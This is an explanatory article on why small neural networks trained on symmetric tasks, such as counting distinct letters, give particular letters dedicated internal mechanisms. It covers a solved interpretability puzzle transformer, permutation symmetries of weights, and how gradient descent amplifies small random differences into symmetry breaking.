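# Arbitrary internal assignments in neural networks trained on symmetric tasks

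## Symmetric tasks and what counts as a symmetric mechanism

Some tasks used to train neural networks treat several inputs as interchangeable. One example is counting the different letters in a string. The string "abac" contains three different letters, and it would still contain three if every a became a b and every b became an a. A network that has mastered such a task often still handles the letters differently internally. It gives one letter its own component and groups others together, although the task doesn't determine which letter gets which treatment.

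Bau Lab's *Count Unique Tokens* (2026), a puzzle from an interpretability research group, asks readers to reverse-engineer a 9,600-parameter transformer that reads ten letters, each from a to j, and outputs the number of distinct ones. The network makes no mistakes on a held-out test set. According to one solver's write-up, *Bau Lab May Mech Interp Puzzle*, the letter b has its own detector in the second layer, while eight of the other letters share components in groups of four. Nothing in the task description distinguishes b from the other letters, so a network with a separate detector for g instead would count just as well.

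### Relabellings and symmetric tasks

*Names Don't Matter* (2026), a paper on transformers for formal reasoning, divides a vocabulary of tokens (the units of text that a network reads) into interchangeable tokens, which can trade names with one another, and tokens whose identity is fixed. A relabelling π is any one-to-one map of the vocabulary onto itself that permutes the interchangeable tokens and leaves the others unchanged. The counting task has 22 tokens: the ten letters, the ten possible answers, a marker for the start of the string and a marker for where the answer goes. Only the letters are interchangeable, so there are 10! = 3,628,800 relabellings. Applying π to a string x replaces every letter with its new name. For example, the π that swaps a and b turns "abac" into "babc".

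Let f(x) be the correct answer for x. In an *invariant* task, relabelling the input leaves the answer where it was:

f(πx) = f(x) for every π and every x.

Counting distinct symbols is invariant. In an *equivariant* task the answer changes its name along with the input:

f(πx) = πf(x).

One symmetric task is to name the symbol that occurs exactly once in a string. For "aabcc" the answer is b. Swapping b and c changes the string to "aacbb" and the answer to c. *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (Bökman and Kahl, 2023) treats invariance as the special case of equivariance in which the transformation leaves the output unchanged.

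In both kinds of task, a network must distinguish between symbols. *Interchangeable Token Embeddings for Extendable Vocabulary and Alpha-Equivalence* (Işık, Cinbis and Aydin Gol, 2024) describes interchangeable tokens as equivalent in meaning yet distinct. The distinctness matters because a counter that could not tell a from b would get "ab" wrong.

In a symmetric task, both the answer rule and the data must be symmetric. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues, 2025) separates the condition on answers, f(πx) = πf(x), from the condition on how often examples occur, p(πx) = p(x). The paper deals mostly with rotations. A baseball appears in photographs at any angle, but a coffee mug tends to have its handle at the side. A mug is still a mug at every angle, so the answer rule is symmetric even though the data are not. Similarly, if the letter *a* appeared in the training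 strings twice as often as any other letter, a network that gave *a* its own detector might be responding to that difference in frequency, so we could not call the choice arbitrary.

To measure such lopsidedness, Lawrence and colleagues train a classifier to tell original examples from randomly transformed ones. An accuracy of 50% means the data are symmetric. For r variants of one example with probabilities θ₁, …, θᵣ, the best possible accuracy is 1 − ½ Σ min(1/r, θᵢ). For example, if the letter a is drawn with probability 0.18 and each of nine other letters with probability 0.82/9, about half as much, the formula gives 54%. Even a nearly twofold difference in frequency is therefore hard to detect from single draws. Several standard datasets of molecules and 3D shapes were very far from symmetric under rotation. Clean cases of interchangeable inputs therefore come mostly from artificial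 tasks, where the experimenter controls the distribution.

### The parts of a small transformer

A transformer first looks up each token in a table, the *token embedding*, which holds one vector per token. From then on each position in the string carries a running vector, the *residual stream*, to which every layer adds its output. In the counting network everything that the layers add comes from *attention heads*. A head at position i computes a score for each position j that it may read:

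score(i, j) = (xᵢW_Q) · (xⱼW_K) / √d

Here xᵢ is the residual stream at position i, W_Q and W_K are learned matrices, and d is the dimension of the two vectors in the product. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then uses these weights to average the vectors xⱼW_VW_O, where W_V and W_O are also learned matrices, and adds the result to position i. W_Q and W_K together form the *query-key (QK) circuit*, which determines where the head reads. W_V and W_O form the *output-value (OV) circuit*, which determines what it copies from there.

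Interpretability work treats the query and key weights as one unit, and the value and output weights as another, because the separate matrices have no fixed meaning. Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems*, point out that transforming the query weights by any invertible matrix and undoing the change in the key weights leaves every attention score the same. The value and output weights can be changed together in the same way.

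After the last layer, a linear map turns the residual stream at the answer position into *logits*, one score for each possible output, and the output with the highest logit is the answer. To find out what a head contributes, researchers *ablate* it by replacing its output with zero, or with its average over many inputs (mean ablation), and see which answers go wrong. The *seed* of a training run is the number that fixes its random choices, mainly the starting weights and the order of the data. Random starting weights already differ a little from letter to letter, and the arbitrary choice arises from these differences.

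### Symbols, positions and features

Like symbols, positions and features can be interchangeable. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally. In some artificial tasks, the experimenter supplies a list of features that are all equally frequent and equally important.

The architecture may not share the task's symmetry, though. Counting does not depend on order, since "abac" and "caab" both contain three different letters. The counting network also has no positional embeddings, which would explicitly mark where each token stands. But its positions are still unequal because it uses a *causal mask*, which sets score(i, j) to minus infinity whenever j comes after i. The first position can attend only to itself, while the last can attend to the whole string. Zuo and Guerzhoy (2024), in *Breaking Symmetry When Training Transformers*, show that with neither the mask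 nor positional encodings, a transformer's prediction at the final token cannot depend on the order of the earlier ones. They also trained transformers on three-digit addition, where order matters. With the mask but no positional encodings, the networks averaged 99.59% accuracy over five runs, so the mask alone supplied enough information about order.

The mask depends on a token's position, not its identity, so swapping the letters a and b throughout the data leaves the mask unchanged. The architecture can therefore explain why a network treats early and late positions differently, but not why it treats b and g differently.

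### Symmetric outputs, symmetric mechanisms and reordered units

A network has *output symmetry* if relabeling the input either leaves its answer unchanged or relabels the answer to match. One can check this from inputs and outputs alone.

*Mechanism symmetry* concerns the steps between input and output. Bökman and Kahl define a version called layerwise equivariance, in which every transformation of the input has a corresponding transformation of each hidden layer, so that transforming before or after a layer gives the same result. In networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, the hidden transformation can only reorder the units, possibly with positive rescaling. Ten detectors, one per letter, form a symmetric mechanism because swapping a and b in the string swaps the values of their two detectors. A single unit that gives all ten letters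 equal weight is also symmetric. Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, found a case with attention heads. In an image network with eight heads, mirroring the picture mirrored most heads' attention patterns in place, while two heads swapped patterns.

*Hidden-unit permutation symmetry* is a different matter, because it has nothing to do with the task. Take a network W₂σ(W₁x), where σ acts on each hidden unit separately, and let P be a matrix that reorders the units. As Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, write it out,

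W₂Pᵀσ(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀPσ(W₁x) = W₂σ(W₁x).

Reordering a layer's hidden units and rewiring their outputs to match does not change the network's function. A layer of d hidden units allows d! such reorderings (*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, 2026). Attention heads can be reordered in the same way (Zhao, Walters and Yu, survey, *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, 2025), so two layers of four heads each have 4! × 4! = 576 equivalent arrangements.

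Reordering the heads can move the b detector from head 0 to head 3, but turning it into a g detector requires swapping the rows for b and g in the token embedding, which amounts to relabelling the input. That swap would usually ruin a network trained on an ordinary task, but on a symmetric task it leaves the network's accuracy unchanged.

Reordering is one of several ways to change the inside of a network while keeping its function. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer and reduced a broad class of such changes to adding, duplicating and scaling hidden features. When two networks have more hidden units than they need, they can compute exactly the same function but differ almost completely in which inputs have similar hidden-layer representations.

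### Symmetric outside, asymmetric inside

Three symbols are enough to separate output symmetry from mechanism symmetry. Let x_a be 1 if a occurs in the string and 0 if it does not, and likewise x_b and x_c. A network with two hidden units can count the distinct symbols as follows:

h₁ = ReLU(x_a), h₂ = ReLU(x_b + x_c), output = h₁ + h₂.

| Symbols present | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 |
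| b | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a, b | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| a, c | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| b, c | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| a, b, c | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The outputs are symmetric even though the hidden values are not. Swapping a and c turns the input {a, b} into {b, c} and changes the hidden values from (1, 1) to (0, 2), but reordering the two units cannot turn (1, 1) into (0, 2). Two other networks, with b or c in the place of a, produce the same outputs.

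This may seem to contradict the main theorem of Shahverdi and colleagues, which derives mechanism symmetry from output symmetry. If a network's outputs are symmetric, relabelling its inputs by rearranging the first-layer weights does not change the function it computes. They assume that the parameters are *identifiable*, meaning that two sets of weights compute the same function only if they differ by a permitted change of the hidden layers, such as a reordering of units. The relabelled network therefore differs from the original only by such a change, which is the definition of mechanism symmetry.

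The theorem does not apply to the three-symbol network because it requires symmetry on every conceivable input, and this network is symmetric only on the inputs that occur. For the values (x_a, x_b, x_c) = (0, 1, −1), which never occur, it outputs 0, but for the same values rearranged as (1, −1, 0), it outputs 1. Bökman and Kahl describe a more realistic case, a set of images in which every shape appears together with its mirror image. A network that detects the shape in only one orientation is then invariant on all the data it will receive. They also give a degenerate example, a unit that depends on only one of its two inputs but has an outgoing weight of zero, so its asymmetry does not affect the output.

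The theorem also does not cover skip connections, which make up a transformer's residual stream, and it is an open problem whether deep networks with softmax attention are identifiable. A perfect test score is also a weaker condition than output symmetry in the theorem's sense, since it requires only that the correct logit be the highest, and the logits can still vary from letter to letter. A trained transformer can therefore count perfectly and still have a detector specific to b.

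Mechanism symmetry sometimes emerges from training. Bökman and Kahl trained image classifiers on pictures and their mirror images, then averaged each network's weights with those of its mirrored copy after reordering the channels to match. Averaging reduced accuracy by a relative 4.0% after ordinary training on mirrored data, but by only 0.19% when training also penalized different answers on mirrored pictures. In the second case, the network and its mirrored copy were therefore nearly reorderings of each other. Mirroring is a very small symmetry, though. It pairs each image filter with one twin, and the first layer has 64 filters to hold the pairs. Ten letters would need ten detector heads, but the counting network has only four per layer.

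### Roles, role assignments and divisions

A *role* is a job inside a network, such as "the symbol that layer 1 head 0 detects" (layer 1 is the second layer, counting from zero). The *role assignment* specifies which input fills which role in one trained network. The *division* specifies the roles and group sizes, but not which inputs fill them. In the three-symbol network, the division is "one symbol alone, two together", and three role assignments fit it because a, b or c can be the one alone.

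The counting network divides its ten letters into groups of one, one, four and four, and each group has its own mechanism. There are 10!/(4! × 4!) = 6,300 possible role assignments, meaning ways to assign the letters to these groups. This count ignores head numbers, so two networks can have the same role assignment even if b's detector is in head 0 in one and head 3 in the other. If head 0 detects b in one network and g in another, their role assignments differ, though the group sizes may be the same.

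## A small transformer that counts distinct symbols

In *Bau Lab May Mech Interp Puzzle*, Eric Enouen worked out what every head does in Bau Lab's counting network, which is small enough for one person to do this. The network receives each string as twelve tokens: a start marker, ten letters and an answer marker.

The residual stream has 32 dimensions. The token embedding and the map to the logits have 22 × 32 parameters each, and each of the two layers has four 32 × 32 attention matrices, for a total of 9,600 parameters. Each layer splits the 32 dimensions among four heads, so each head's queries, keys and values have eight dimensions. The model has no feed-forward layers or normalization. Softmax is the only nonlinear step that can combine information from different tokens.

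### How separate contributions add up to a count

The map from the residual stream to the logits is linear, so each head adds its own amount to the logit of each answer. A fixed addition per letter is enough for counting. Suppose that the constant part of the stream gives answer k a logit of −k², and that every distinct letter in the string adds 2k. With n distinct letters, the logit of answer k is

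2nk − k² = n² − (n − k)²,

which is highest at k = n. For n = 3, the answers 2, 3 and 4 get logits of 8, 9 and 8. A fourth letter adds 4, 6 and 8 to these and makes 4 the winner. Enouen calls such an addition a rightward shift, because it moves the peak towards the larger answers. The trained network need not follow this exact formula, but the formula shows why "+1" can be the same vector whatever the count was before.

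Repeated letters need no special treatment. If a head puts all its weight on the copies of one letter, it returns the average of their value vectors. These vectors are identical, so the average is the same however many copies there are. Attention is therefore better at detecting whether a letter is present than at counting its copies, which suits the task of counting distinct letters.

### Two letters with their own detectors

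In layer 0, no other letter attends to b in any of the four heads, and b attends only to itself or to the start marker. The residual stream at b therefore contains no information about the rest of the string. In layer 1, head 0 at the answer marker attends only to b if the string contains one, and only to the start marker if not. The difference between the head's outputs in these two cases is the shift that corresponds to one count.

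Enouen traces b's isolation to strongly negative key scores in all four layer 0 heads. That explains why other letters don't attend to b, but not fully why b doesn't attend to them, since an attention score depends on the query as well as the key. Perhaps b's query points roughly opposite to the other letters' queries, so that b's key scores low with their queries but high with its own.

The letter f also has a detector, but it is less selective, because f puts only 62% of its layer 0 attention on itself and picks up some information about other letters with the rest. Head 1 of layer 1 attends to f when f is present, and otherwise to g, d or h. Again, the difference between the head's outputs in these two cases adds one to the count.

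This rule doesn't cover strings that contain none of f, g, d and h, such as "aaaaaaaaaa". About 0.6% of strings whose letters are drawn uniformly at random fall into this group. The network made no mistakes on its test set for any count from 1 to 10, so head 1 presumably has another fallback with much the same output.

### Four letters that mark later positions

Each layer 0 head tracks one of the letters a, h, d and g, which Enouen calls anchors. Once an a has occurred, every later letter other than b and f puts all its head 0 attention on it, and head 0 writes a's vector into that letter's residual stream. The other three heads do the same for h, d and g. A position late in the string thus accumulates a "fingerprint", Enouen's term for the record of which anchors have occurred.

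Head 2 of layer 1 reads the fingerprint and shifts the logits in proportion to the number of anchors in it. It has to read from a position whose fingerprint is complete. The network has no positional embeddings to mark the end of the string, but positions with fuller fingerprints get higher key scores, so the head tends to attend to late positions. The last letter that is neither b nor f always has a complete fingerprint, because every anchor in the string is at or before it.

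Enouen tested this by forcing head 2 to read from a chosen position. Accuracy was 100% when it read from the last letter other than b and f, and 0.2% when it read from the first. The letters f and b do not affect the record because head 2 gives no weight to f, and nothing in layer 0 reads b.

### Four letters that weaken a query

The same four layer 0 heads serve a second function at the answer marker. The answer marker's query differs from a letter's query, so a head can attend to one letter from the answer marker and another letter from every other position.

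| Layer 0 head | Letter it marks for later letters | Letter it reports to the answer marker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | a | i |
| 1 | h | j |
| 2 | d | c |
| 3 | g | e |

When c, e, i or j is present, its head writes a vector into the answer marker's residual stream, from which the layer 1 heads compute their queries. Each of the four vectors shifts the query of layer 1 head 3 almost exactly opposite to its normal direction (cosine similarity about 0.98), so each extra letter makes the query shorter. Because the four shifts are nearly parallel, the query depends on how many of these letters are present but hardly at all on which ones.

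With none of the four letters in the string, head 3 strongly favours the start marker, whose value vector pushes the answer towards low counts. A shorter query weakens that preference, and the predicted count goes up by about one per letter. Enouen reports the product of the query with the start marker's key as the letters accumulate:

| Letters from c, e, i, j present | Query-key score for the start marker | Attention weight under the assumptions below |
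|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.2 | 99% |
| 1 | 11.6 | 85% |
| 2 | 8.9 | 68% |
| 3 | 6.3 | 46% |
| 4 | 3.6 | 25% |

The scores fall by 7.6 for the first letter and by about 2.7 for each of the others, while the count has to rise by one each time. Softmax may turn these uneven drops in score into roughly even drops in attention weight. The last column illustrates this with calculated rather than measured weights, assuming that the other eleven positions score about zero and that the reported scores have not yet been divided by the usual √8. The weight on the start marker then falls by 14, 17, 22 and 21 percentage points. If the reported scores already include the division, the same assumption about the other positions would leave the weight almost unchanged until the fourth letter, and this explanation would fail.

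### How well the tests support this account

The strongest evidence comes from Enouen's mean ablation of the layer 1 heads, one at a time. For all four heads, accuracy fell to 0% on strings with the ablated head's letters and stayed at 100% on strings without them. The predicted count dropped by roughly the number of distinct letters in the string that belonged to the head's group.

An additive count predicts a fall to exactly 0%, even with the loss of only one head in eight. If head 0 supplies the whole contribution of b, losing it makes the count one too low for every string with a b, so every answer is wrong. A backup detector elsewhere in the network would have kept some answers correct. The size of the drop also suggests that the averages used to replace the heads' outputs came mostly from strings without the group's letters. An average over all strings would lie between "b present"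 and "b absent", so it would also have disturbed the count for strings without a b.

The evidence for the pairing of letters in layer 0 is somewhat weaker. Accuracy stayed at 100% when each head was forced to pass its designated letter to the answer marker, as in the table, which shows that the pattern is sufficient. Forcing head 0 to pass j instead of i would test whether the pairing is also necessary, as forcing head 2 to read from the first position did for that head.

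These findings come from one analyst's interpretation of one network. The puzzle closed on May 31, 2026. Bau Lab has not posted solutions alongside it, and there is no other known public solution that could confirm or contradict Enouen's. There is also no known report of anyone retraining the network from another seed, although the code and training scripts are public, according to Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* (2026).

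### Counting the equivalent role assignments

In Enouen's account, the network has ten roles, and each letter fills one. One role is to be the letter that layer 1 head 0 detects, another is to be the letter that layer 1 head 1 detects, and each of the four layer 0 heads has two more. The letters can be assigned to the roles in 3,628,800 ways, each corresponding to a network that counts equally well.

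Some of these role assignments differ only in how the heads are numbered. If a trades places with h, and i with j, head 0 does what head 1 did and vice versa, and swapping the two heads restores the original network. The four layer 0 heads can be reordered in 4! = 24 ways, so 3,628,800 / 24 = 151,200 role assignments remain. Counting by groups gives the same number, because there are 6,300 ways to sort the letters into the four groups and, for each of those, 24 ways to pair the four anchors with the four letters of the last group.

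The figure of 151,200 assumes that the four layer 0 heads do identical work on different letters, which is only approximately true of the real network. When f is absent, layer 1 head 1 falls back on g, d or h but not on a, so the head responsible for the letter a differs from the other three. If only those three are interchangeable, the divisor is 3! = 6 and the number of assignments rises to 604,800. No two heads have exactly the same trained weights, so if every difference counts, all 3,628,800 networks are distinct. Under any of these counts, training produced one of a very large number of networks that would perform the task equally well.

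### An earlier network with a divided alphabet

Bau Lab acknowledges that its puzzles follow the model of the monthly challenges Callum McDougall ran for ARENA, an AI safety training programme. McDougall's August 2023 challenge used a similar network on a related task. At every position in a string, the network had to name the first character that had occurred only once so far. For "deda", the correct answers are d, d, e and e. The network had two layers of three heads, with normalization but no feed-forward layers, and reached about 99% accuracy.

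Some layer 0 heads attended from a repeated letter back to its earlier copies. The layer 1 heads used this to lower the logits of repeated letters, while other paths raised the logits of letters that appeared early and looked likely to be the answer. Each letter was handled by exactly one of the three layer 1 heads. Head 0 handled a and c, head 1 handled d, e, f and j, and head 2 handled b, g, h and i.

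This is *vocabulary splitting*, in which different attention heads handle different subsets of the symbols. It also occurs in networks that sort lists. There are 1,575 ways to divide ten letters into groups of two, four and four, and the task gives no reason to prefer any of them. McDougall suspected that groups of three, three and four would have worked better, and remarked that there were many ways the network could have implemented a better algorithm. In the counting network, the groups rely on different mechanisms, whereas the three heads in McDougall's network did the same kind of job on different letters.

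### A nearly symmetric mechanism for the same architecture

The counting network did not have to divide its alphabet into groups, because the following construction lets two layers of four narrow heads count another way. If dividing the alphabet were the only way to count, the split would be necessary and only the choice of letters in each group would be arbitrary. The construction is a design on paper, and nobody has found it in a trained copy of this network.

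The idea is to check at each position whether its letter has occurred before, then count the first occurrences at the answer marker. In *Thinking Like Transformers*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) wrote a program with the same two steps in RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. RASP programs can use position numbers and arbitrary calculations at each position. The counting network has neither, so it has to use the causal mask and softmax instead.

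One layer 0 head does the comparison. Give each letter a code of five numbers, with two letters on each axis:

a = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), b = (−1, 0, 0, 0, 0), c = (0, 1, 0, 0, 0), d = (0, −1, 0, 0, 0),

and so on up to j. The product of a code with itself is 1, and with any other code it is 0 or −1. Let the queries and keys carry these codes, scaled so that a match scores 15 and a mismatch scores 0 or −15. A sixth dimension gives the start marker a score of 15 from every letter. If a letter has now occurred c times, counting the present occurrence, its attention is spread almost evenly over c copies and the start marker. The start marker gets a weight of 1/(c + 1).

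If the head copies only a signal that the start marker carries, a symbol's first occurrence receives a mark of 1/2, its second 1/3, and its third 1/4. The letters of "abac" therefore receive 1/2, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The mask is essential because without it, both copies of "a" would attend to each other and receive the same mark.

One layer 1 head at the answer marker does the counting. Its score for each letter is 60 times the mark, which is 30 for a first occurrence and 20 or less for a repeat. After softmax, a repeat has less than 1/20,000 of the weight of a first occurrence. Set the start marker's score so that it weighs as much as ten first occurrences. If the string has n distinct letters, the start marker's weight is very nearly

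w = 10/(10 + n).

For "abac" this is 10/13, or about 0.77. The head writes w into the residual stream of the answer marker.

What remains is to turn w into an answer with a linear map. Write wₖ for the value that w takes when there are k distinct letters, and let the logit of answer k be

C(2w·wₖ − wₖ²) = C(w² − (w − wₖ)²),

where C is a positive constant. The wₖ are fixed numbers, so the left-hand side is linear in w, and the constant term can come from the answer marker's own embedding. The highest logit belongs to the wₖ closest to w, which is the one with k = n.

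The design fits in the model, using two of the eight heads, six of the eight dimensions in the wider head, and about ten of the 32 residual stream dimensions. The small weights that leak to mismatched letters and repeats change the effective value of n by less than 0.001, far too little to alter an answer.

However, it cannot be perfectly symmetric with heads of this width. Perfect symmetry would require the same score for every match and another score for every mismatch. A 10 × 10 table of such scores has a rank of at least nine, and a head of width eight can only produce tables of rank eight or less. In the code above, a and b are opposites while a and c are perpendicular, so even this design pairs letters arbitrarily. The effect is tiny, because a mismatched letter gets less than a millionth of the weight of a match, whether or not it is the opposite letter.

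*When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) studies a transformer that counts how often the last token of a string has occurred by attending to its copies. As in the design above, softmax yields something proportional to 1 over the count. The paper proves that a feed-forward layer needs a width proportional to the length of the string to turn this back into the count. This does not rule out the counting network, which has no feed-forward layer, because the network only has to pick one of ten answer tokens, and taking the highest of the ten logits does the inversion.

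The symmetric design has to distinguish close values of w. The values for nine and ten distinct letters differ by only 0.026, so C must be about 1,400 for the right answer to lead by one logit. The additive scheme with logits of 2nk − k² gets the same lead without amplification. Needing such a large C might make the symmetric design harder to reach by training, though nobody has tested this on the counting network.

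Experiments on related tasks show that training can produce the first half of the design. Weiss and colleagues trained a one-layer, one-head transformer to report how often each letter in a string occurs. It reached 100% accuracy and attended to the matching letters and the start marker, as in their program. In *Understanding Counting in Small Transformers*, Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024) call this kind of solution relation-based counting and find that architectural details determine whether a model can implement it. The network of Weiss and colleagues had plenty of room, with a 256-dimensional embedding for 26 letters.

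They also tried a task that does require identifying first occurrences: for each letter, count how many distinct letters are equally frequent. Two-layer networks with two heads per layer learned it to 99.6% accuracy, but their attention did not fully match the program. When the training objective also rewarded the program's attention patterns, a network adopted them and reached 99.9%. The architecture could therefore implement the intended mechanism, but ordinary training produced a different one.

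## Why training breaks the symmetry

On a symmetric task, only chance can make training treat one letter differently from another. Gradient descent itself is not biased toward any letter, but it preserves these random differences and can enlarge them until one letter has its own detector.

### Relabelled weights stay relabelled

Let θ stand for all the weights of a network and F(x; θ) for its output on the string x. Let T_πθ be the same weights after the relabelling π has permuted the letters' rows in the token embedding. The new network treats a relabelled string exactly as the old one treated the original:

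F(πx; T_πθ) = F(x; θ).

The loss L(θ) is the average of ℓ(F(x; θ), f(x)) over the data, where ℓ measures how far the output is from the correct answer f(x). In an invariant task, πx has the same correct answer as x and occurs equally often. We can therefore average over the strings πx instead of the strings x:

L(T_πθ) = average of ℓ(F(πx; T_πθ), f(πx)) = average of ℓ(F(x; θ), f(x)) = L(θ).

The relabelled weights have the same loss. Since T_π only reorders the coordinates of θ, the gradient at the relabelled weights is the old gradient in the new order, ∇L(T_πθ) = T_π∇L(θ). One step of gradient descent with learning rate η then gives

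T_πθ − η∇L(T_πθ) = T_π(θ − η∇L(θ)).

The right-hand side is the relabelled result of the original step. The same argument applies to every later step. So if a run from θ₀ ends with a b detector in head 0, a run from the same weights with the rows for b and g swapped ends with a g detector in head 0.

*Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) proves a general version for fully connected networks. In its introductory example, two people solve the same linear regression by gradient descent, but one records the inputs in a different coordinate system. Both get the same solution, each in their own coordinates.

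In an equivariant task, renaming the inputs also renames the answers, so T_π must also permute the rows of the output map. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) uses this in a scheme for training on someone else's server. The data owner shuffles the class labels, shuffles the rows of the last weight matrix to match, and reverses the shuffle after training.

### Symmetric starts and random starts

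If relabelling leaves the starting weights unchanged, so that T_πθ₀ = θ₀, then the original and relabelled runs are identical, and T_πθ = θ holds at every later step. This start would be useless for the counting network, because all ten letters would share one embedding throughout training.

In more useful symmetric starts, the weights stay the same when relabelling is combined with reordering the hidden units. In a network with one detector per letter, for example, swapping a and b and then swapping their detectors restores the original weights. Training preserves this kind of symmetry too. In *On the Principle of Least Symmetry Breaking in Shallow ReLU Models*, Arjevani and Field (2019) state the general rule that under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, the weights can gain symmetry but never lose it.

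Random starting weights are almost never symmetric. Training code usually draws every letter's embedding independently from the same distribution, so θ₀ and T_πθ₀ are equally likely as starting weights. The trained networks they lead to are therefore equally likely too. A role assignment is arbitrary in the sense that, before training, every relabelling of a possible trained network is as likely as the original.

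If a run produces the counting network's division into groups of one, one, four and four, all 6,300 role assignments are equally likely. The argument does not establish how likely that division is. It also does not rule out a fully symmetric trained network, since relabelling such a network leaves it unchanged. The assignment is arbitrary but still has a cause. Once the seed is fixed, the starting weights and the data determine which letter gets the detector.

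### What the argument requires

The argument needs symmetric data, starting weights that treat the letters alike, and an optimizer that applies the same rule to every coordinate. Most common training methods meet the last condition. Adam, for example, scales the step for each weight by a running record of that weight's gradients. The scaling depends on the choice of coordinates, so rotating the inputs can change the result, but merely reordering them cannot. Li and colleagues list which combinations preserve which transformations of the input:

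| Optimizer | Starting weights of the first layer | Penalty on large weights | Transformations covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, AdaGrad | independent draws from one distribution | any ℓₚ norm | permutations |
| Gradient descent, with or without momentum | independent Gaussian draws | ℓ₂ norm | rotations and reflections, including permutations |
| Newton's method | all zero | none | all invertible linear maps |

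*On the non-universality of deep learning* (2022) extends the result to training on small batches, and *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) proves it for a two-layer network that learns modular addition.

The encoding of the input letters can violate the second condition. Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2020), in *Generalizing Outside the Training Set*, trained networks to accept two-letter words such as AA and reject words such as AG. The training words contained no Y or Z, so exchanging Y and Z in the second position left the data unchanged. Their theorem then implies that the networks' ratings of YY and YZ have the same distribution over random initializations.

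In 40 runs with one-hot codes, which give each letter its own coordinate, the ratings of the new words showed no discernible pattern. When each letter instead had a random code with three ones in 26 places, the networks rated YY and ZZ higher on average than YZ and ZY. Two such codes can have a one in the same place, so swapping two letters is no longer equivalent to reordering coordinates. A learned token embedding avoids this problem because it is a matrix that multiplies one-hot codes.

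Penalties on the weights can also favour particular inputs. *Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) introduced brain-inspired modular training to make networks easier to interpret. The method places the units of each layer along a line and penalizes long connections. An input at the end of the line is farther from the hidden units, on average, than an input in the middle, so its connections tend to be penalized more.

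Asymmetric data can favour one choice over another, even if every letter is equally frequent. If the letter a occurred mostly in strings with many distinct letters, for example, detecting it would provide information about the rest of the string. Lawrence and colleagues analyse this effect in ridge regression, a form of linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Even when the correct answers are symmetric, forcing the model to be symmetric can increase its error, because doing so removes asymmetric features that correlate with useful symmetric ones.

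A finite training set is never exactly symmetric, even if its source is. When each run draws a fresh set, the irregularities favour every letter equally often, and the argument still holds. But if every run reuses the same file, the same irregularities recur and might bias many seeds towards the same letter. An experimenter can rule this out by renaming the letters at random before each run.

### Why small differences grow

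Starting weights differ only slightly from letter to letter, and training could in principle erase the differences. A small model with two inputs shows when it enlarges them instead. Let a and b be the strengths with which one part of a network represents the two inputs, and let the loss be

L = −(a² + b²)/2 + (a⁴ + b⁴)/4 + c·a²b²/2.

The first term rewards representing either input, and the second limits how strong each representation can become. The third penalizes representing both at once. This kind of penalty arises in superposition, where a network represents more features than it has dimensions and the features interfere. The constant c sets how strongly the two representations compete. This model is an illustration and was not fitted to any real network.

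Gradient flow changes the two strengths at the rates

da/dt = a(1 − a² − c·b²) and db/dt = b(1 − b² − c·a²).

Both rates are zero at the symmetric point a² = b² = 1/(1 + c). To see whether this point is stable, we need the curvature of the loss there. The second derivative with respect to a is 2/(1 + c), and so is the one with respect to b. The mixed derivative is 2c/(1 + c). Along the direction a + b, in which both strengths rise together, the curvature is therefore 2. Along a − b, in which one rises as the other falls, it is

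(2 − 2c)/(1 + c).

This is negative when c exceeds 1, so the symmetric point is then a saddle: a minimum along one direction and a maximum along the other. For c = 2 the curvature along a − b is −2/3, and a small difference near the saddle grows like e^(2t/3). Starting from a = 0.010 and b = 0.011, the run goes as follows, with t equal to the learning rate times the number of steps:

| t | a | b | Loss |
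|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 0.073 | 0.081 | −0.006 |
| 4 | 0.382 | 0.431 | −0.125 |
| 6 | 0.469 | 0.672 | −0.173 |
| 8 | 0.252 | 0.866 | −0.217 |
| 10 | 0.050 | 0.988 | −0.249 |
| 12 | 0.007 | 1.000 | −0.250 |

At first both strengths grow and b stays about 10% ahead, because the competition term is negligible while a and b are small. Once they are large enough to interfere, b's lead widens. a peaks at about 0.49 shortly after t = 5 and then falls towards zero, so the network first learns the losing input and later drops it.

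Starting from (0.011, 0.010) swaps the two columns, so a ends at 1. Starting from exactly (0.010, 0.010) takes both strengths to 0.577, where they stay at a loss of −1/6, although the asymmetric solutions on either side have a lower loss of −1/4. With c = 0.5, the curvature along a − b is positive, and even the unequal start leads to a = b = 0.816. A random start therefore produces an asymmetric network only if the symmetric solution is unstable or the start lies closer to an asymmetric one.

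Ziyin and colleagues observed a similar process among hidden units in real networks. They started a small network with weights so close to zero that its units were nearly identical, then measured the distances between units during training. The loss fell quickly around when units moved apart and stayed nearly flat in between. Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they cannot separate, just as two inputs with equal strengths cannot separate in the model above.

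Ziyin and colleagues note that some features of training favour symmetric states, including weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, and strong noise from small batches. The final network depends on whether these influences outweigh the gain from specialization.

### How small a difference can matter

Because the lead grows exponentially, its initial size mainly affects the timing of the outcome. Near the saddle with c = 2, an initial lead a thousand times smaller delays the outcome by only about 10 units of t.

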